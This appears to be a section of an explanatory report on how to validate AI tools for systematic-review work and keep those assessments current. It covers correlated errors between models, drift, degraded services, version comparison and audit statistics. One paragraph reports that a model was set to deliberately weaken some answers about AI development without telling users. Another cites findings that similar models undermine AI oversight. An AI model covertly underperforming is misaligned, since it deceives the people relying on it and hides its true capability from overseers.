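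Litvak's results show that AI systems' mistakes are far from independent. If the eleven systems and settings in that test had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but they missed seven. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the issues they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that overlap is agreement on real problems, but a second AI reviewer still adds less that is new than a second person would.

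*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, so although better models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones are harder for another model to catch.

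Checking an AI's work with a different type of AI doesn't necessarily catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make grading decisions. The language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors. If two models accept both, we can see the contradiction without knowing the right answer. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a study of 15 open models, points out that two models can both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are then consistent, so only outside evidence can reveal the mistake.

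Rerunning the same model is cheaper than adding another, but it doesn't always find more errors. On SPOT, o3 found 18% of the errors in one try and 38% in four. In Litvak's test, running each general-purpose model three times found nothing new. Extra runs also add false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs, someone would have to check about 100 possible problems to find one critical error.

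A second check is more likely to catch a shared mistake if it uses evidence that the first system didn't have. For example, a program could recalculate a suspicious number from the raw data, and a system checking a citation could be required to quote the passage in the cited paper that supports the claim.

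## How assessments go out of date and how to renew them

A benchmark score or a team's own validation study describes one system doing one kind of work at one time. The result can go out of date because the system changes, because people start giving it different work, or because the test becomes less informative. The first two are usually called drift. Pan and colleagues write that evidence of reliability holds only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same.

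### How fast scores have risen

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly AI performance on practical work is changing. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, half of which had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

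In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026. These percentages are consistent with 6, 38 and 99 successes out of 240 projects. So the best system now completes at least 93 (40%) of the 234 projects that the best agent failed in 2025.

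The reason is partly better models and partly the test setup. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

Scores in research mathematics rose even faster. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

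Findings that no AI system can do a task go out of date fastest, because they cover every available system and each new release could disprove them. A finding that a system can do a task may last longer, but it applies only to the system that passed. The service a team uses can also get worse, even though the best score recorded on a benchmark can't fall.

### When the work changes or the test loses its force

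In the earlier screening example, the system had a recall of 97% on English records and 80% on German ones. One in ten relevant records was in German, so overall recall was 95.3%. Suppose the team adds some European databases, and four in ten relevant records are now in German. Overall recall falls to 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 80%, or 90.2%. The system hasn't changed, so rerunning the original test would give the original score.

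A team can spot many changes in the incoming records without labelling anything. It can measure their typical length, the share in each language, and the share with no abstract, then compare these figures with the test sample. These figures won't show every change. For example, if the reviewers start to interpret an inclusion criterion more strictly, some of the right answers change even though the records look the same.

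A team's own test can become contaminated once the team publishes its review, because the list of included studies is then public. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and they block certain websites because some of the professionals' work is partly online.

A test also becomes less informative when systems get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated. A saturated test can still show that a system meets a threshold, but it can't rank two very good systems.

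Automatic graders can go out of date too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as much work from four older models as human graders did (3.3%). The researchers then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
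| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. For one project, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was malformed. A grader can only notice this by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which AI agents still do badly. A team that uses an AI grader should therefore compare its grades with human grades again whenever the system being graded changes.

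### Changes in named services

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version mostly answered without the requested reasoning, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. It classified about 99% of the numbers as not prime, which guaranteed a score of around 50% because half of them were prime. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 50% to 76% over the same months.

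The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and neither really checked for divisors. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability.

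When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, the drop remained. The choice of numbers may explain why the two tests gave different results. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could probably recognise an even number as composite, even if it only guessed on the hard cases.

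When a model's score drops, the right response depends on whether its behaviour or its capability has changed. A new prompt may restore the score if the model still has the ability, but otherwise the team needs another model. Until someone fixes the prompt, a change in behaviour affects the work just as a loss of capability would. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that a change in behaviour can break products and routines that people have built around a model.

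Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded several Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

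Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide such a fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wrong servers reduced accuracy from 95% to 80%. Overall accuracy would be 92.6% if 16% of requests were affected, and 94.9% if 0.8% were. A 500-item test has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it might miss the first drop and would almost certainly miss the second. But the routing was "sticky" (follow-up requests tended to go to the same server), so some users would have had 80% accuracy for a whole session.

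The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers also varied by provider. It was at most 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had gotten worse, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer.

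Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks and found no decline. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction. None of the three changes affected developers who called the same models directly from their own software. A team that controlled its own scaffold would therefore have avoided these faults, but not the server faults of 2025.

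A safety filter can change which model answers a request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It agreed to make the restriction visible after researchers protested, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that AI companies should take guaranteeing how they run a deployed model as seriously as specifying how it should behave.

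The average of 0.03% is a poor guide to any one group, since a laboratory that studies how to train language models might have triggered the restriction often. Biologists can face the same problem in a visible form. When Fable 5.2's biology filter flags a request, most applications pass it by default to Claude Opus 5, an older model. A biology team that tests Fable 5.2 may therefore be testing a mixture of two models, and an adjustment to the filter changes the mixture. The team should record which model produced each answer.

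A provider can also replace a model while still accepting requests under the old name. While Kelly and colleagues were writing *Humanity's First Exam* in the summer of 2026, they used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions. Google retired the model before they could evaluate it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the results. A team that hadn't noticed the change could have published scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash under the older name.

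### Comparing an old version with a new one

Suppose a team has a test of 500 abstracts. The current version of the system gets 450 right, and its replacement gets 460. The team can learn much more by comparing the results on each abstract than by comparing the totals.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 430 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

The new version repaired 30 errors and introduced 20. The standard way to analyse such a table is McNemar's test, which ignores the 450 abstracts where the two versions were both right or both wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of the other 50 is as likely to be a repair as a new error, like a coin toss. In 50 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 happens about 20% of the time. (A common shortcut is to calculate (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20), which is 2.0 here. It would have to exceed 3.84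 to meet the usual 5% standard.)

The gain of 2 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. If the team had compared the two totals as though they came from different abstracts, the interval would have been wider, from −1.5 to 5.5 points.

The strength of the evidence depends on both the gain and the number of results that changed. If the new version had repaired 15 errors and introduced 5, it would also have gained ten abstracts, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance only about 4% of the time. With 10 repairs and no new errors, that probability falls to 0.2%.

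Some of the 50 changes may not come from the update. In the gaze review, two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same procedure disagreed on 8% of records, and here the old and new versions differ on 10%. The team should run the old version twice to see how often its answers change without an update. It can then rerun the 20 abstracts that only the new version got wrong, several times on each version. If the old version is right every time and the new one is wrong every time on an abstract, the update almost certainly caused the error.

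The 20 new errors matter even if the overall gain is real, because the team's checks are designed around the old version's weaknesses. Suppose all 50 of the old version's errors were on German abstracts, so people screen those abstracts by hand and catch the errors. The new version fixes 30 of them but makes 20 new errors on English abstracts, which nobody checks. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the number of uncaught errors rises from 0 to 20. The team has to find out where the new errors are and move its checks there before switching to the new version.

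Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often two versions gave different final answers. In a task about counting numbers with a certain property, 68% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. A team that has used the old version for half of a dataset should be wary of finishing with the new one, since a difference between the halves could come from the switch. Rerunning everything is often safer.

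### A routine for keeping an assessment current

The first step is to pin the system, which means keeping as much of it as possible unchanged. Where a provider offers dated versions of a model, the team should use one instead of a name that always points to the latest version. It should also fix the reasoning effort and keep copies of the prompt and scaffold. If the system stores notes from earlier work, the team should save a copy of them with the test results, since they are part of the system too. Pinning has limits, because providers retire old versions and can have faults like those of 2025. A team that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids both problems, though it may have to accept a weaker model.

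The second is a private test set with some fresh items in every round. The team might keep 400 of its 500 abstracts to compare with earlier results and replace the other 100 with recent ones. The fresh items reflect the current workload and are less likely to be in a model's training data. If the system scores much higher on the old items, they may have leaked, or the work may have become harder. With samples of this size, though, a system with 90% accuracy could show a gap of up to about 7 points by chance. Saving every output is also important, because the old version of the system may no longer be available when the team wants to compare it with a new one.

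The team should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. For abstract screening, the rules might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, provider or scaffold | Run the full test and compare with the old version item by item |
| Edited prompt or changed setting | Run the full test, which needs no new labels |
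| New database, language or inclusion criterion | Label and test records from the new part of the workload |
| Too many errors in an audit | Stop accepting unchecked output until the team finds the cause |
| Expiry date reached | Run the full test with fresh items |
| Major new model from any company | Retry tasks that earlier systems failed |

These rules work only for changes the team knows about. To detect the others, it can rerun a small set of items on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this on a large scale, asking ChatGPT fixed questions every day and every month. Suppose a team picks 50 abstracts that the system has always got right. A fault that ruins 16% of answers has an over 99.9% chance of affecting at least one of them. If it ruins 0.8%, the chance is only 33% per run, although daily runs would probably catch it within a week. The team should spread the requests over the day so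 they don't all reach the same server.

Providers' status pages can't replace this kind of check. In October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* reported a possible problem with one of the company's models. The first notice listed the affected services but didn't indicate whether answers were worse or only slower.

A scheduled test still uses old items, so the team also needs to audit a random sample of live output. Suppose the system had a 2% error rate at validation. The team could check 100 decisions a month with an alarm limit of 6 errors, or 300 with a limit of 12.

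| True error rate | Chance of an alarm, 100 checked | Chance of an alarm, 300 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 38% | 82% |
| 10% | 94% | over 99% |

The smaller audit detects a severe decline quickly, but it takes between two and three months on average to detect that errors have more than doubled. The team can improve on this by keeping a running total. If the monthly counts are 4, 5, 4 and 5, no single month triggers the alarm, but 18 errors in 400 decisions is far more than the expected 8. The team also has to set the limit for the running total in advance, because checking the total every month creates many chances of a false alarm.

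Wrongly excluded studies are too rare for a small random audit of the exclusions to find them reliably. A better way to check recall is to slip records known to be relevant into ordinary batches and see whether the system keeps them.

Every assessment should also have an expiry date, since the team may not notice every change. Six months seems reasonable for a pinned system on stable work, though no evidence supports an exact figure. Cochrane's table of recommendations on AI tools for systematic reviews includes the date (February 2026) in its title, so readers can at least see how old the advice is.

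For tasks that earlier systems failed, the team can keep 20 or so of the failed items in a file and try them on each major new model. This takes little time because the right answers are already known. If a model does well, the team should run a full validation study on new records before delegating the task. Task length is not a good guide to which tasks to retry, since agents' success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as the time a professional needs goes up. It makes more sense to start with the tasks that would save the most work if delegated.

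### The cost of renewal and the people who check

Checking 100 abstract-screening decisions a month, at a minute each, takes about 20 hours a year. Having two experts each label 100 new records three times a year adds 10 hours. In those 30 hours, one person could screen 1,800 abstracts by hand. Renewal is clearly worthwhile for a group that screens 20,000 abstracts a year, which would take a person about 333 hours, but not for one that screens 2,000. A team with a single review can avoid most of this work by running the whole job within a few days of validating the system, before much can change.

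This calculation assumes that the people who check the output find every error. That becomes less likely as the system improves, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. A checker who has read 200 correct decisions in a row may well skim the next one.

A less attentive checker also distorts the audit. Suppose the true error rate rises from 2% to 5%, but the checker, who used to catch every error, now catches only 40% of them. The audit finds a 2% error rate both times, and the team concludes that nothing has changed. If the checker's attention slips while the system stays the same, the system appears to improve.

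The team can measure the checker's catch rate by planting errors, as it would for an AI checker. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate (if the checker finds 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval is 31% to 83%), so it is better to combine results from several months. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help the checker stay alert. The team has to remove the planted errors afterwards so they don't end up in the review.

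It is harder to keep people skilled than to keep them attentive. Someone who only approves or rejects a system's decisions gets little practice at making them, and new members of the team may never learn how. One remedy is to have people screen a small random share of the records without seeing the system's answers. This takes no longer than an ordinary audit of the same records if most of the time goes into reading abstracts, and it prevents the checker from just agreeing with the system. It also keeps the team able to screen records if the system becomes unavailable. When Anthropic temporarily suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a team that had delegated its screening to that model would have had to do the work itself or validate a replacement.
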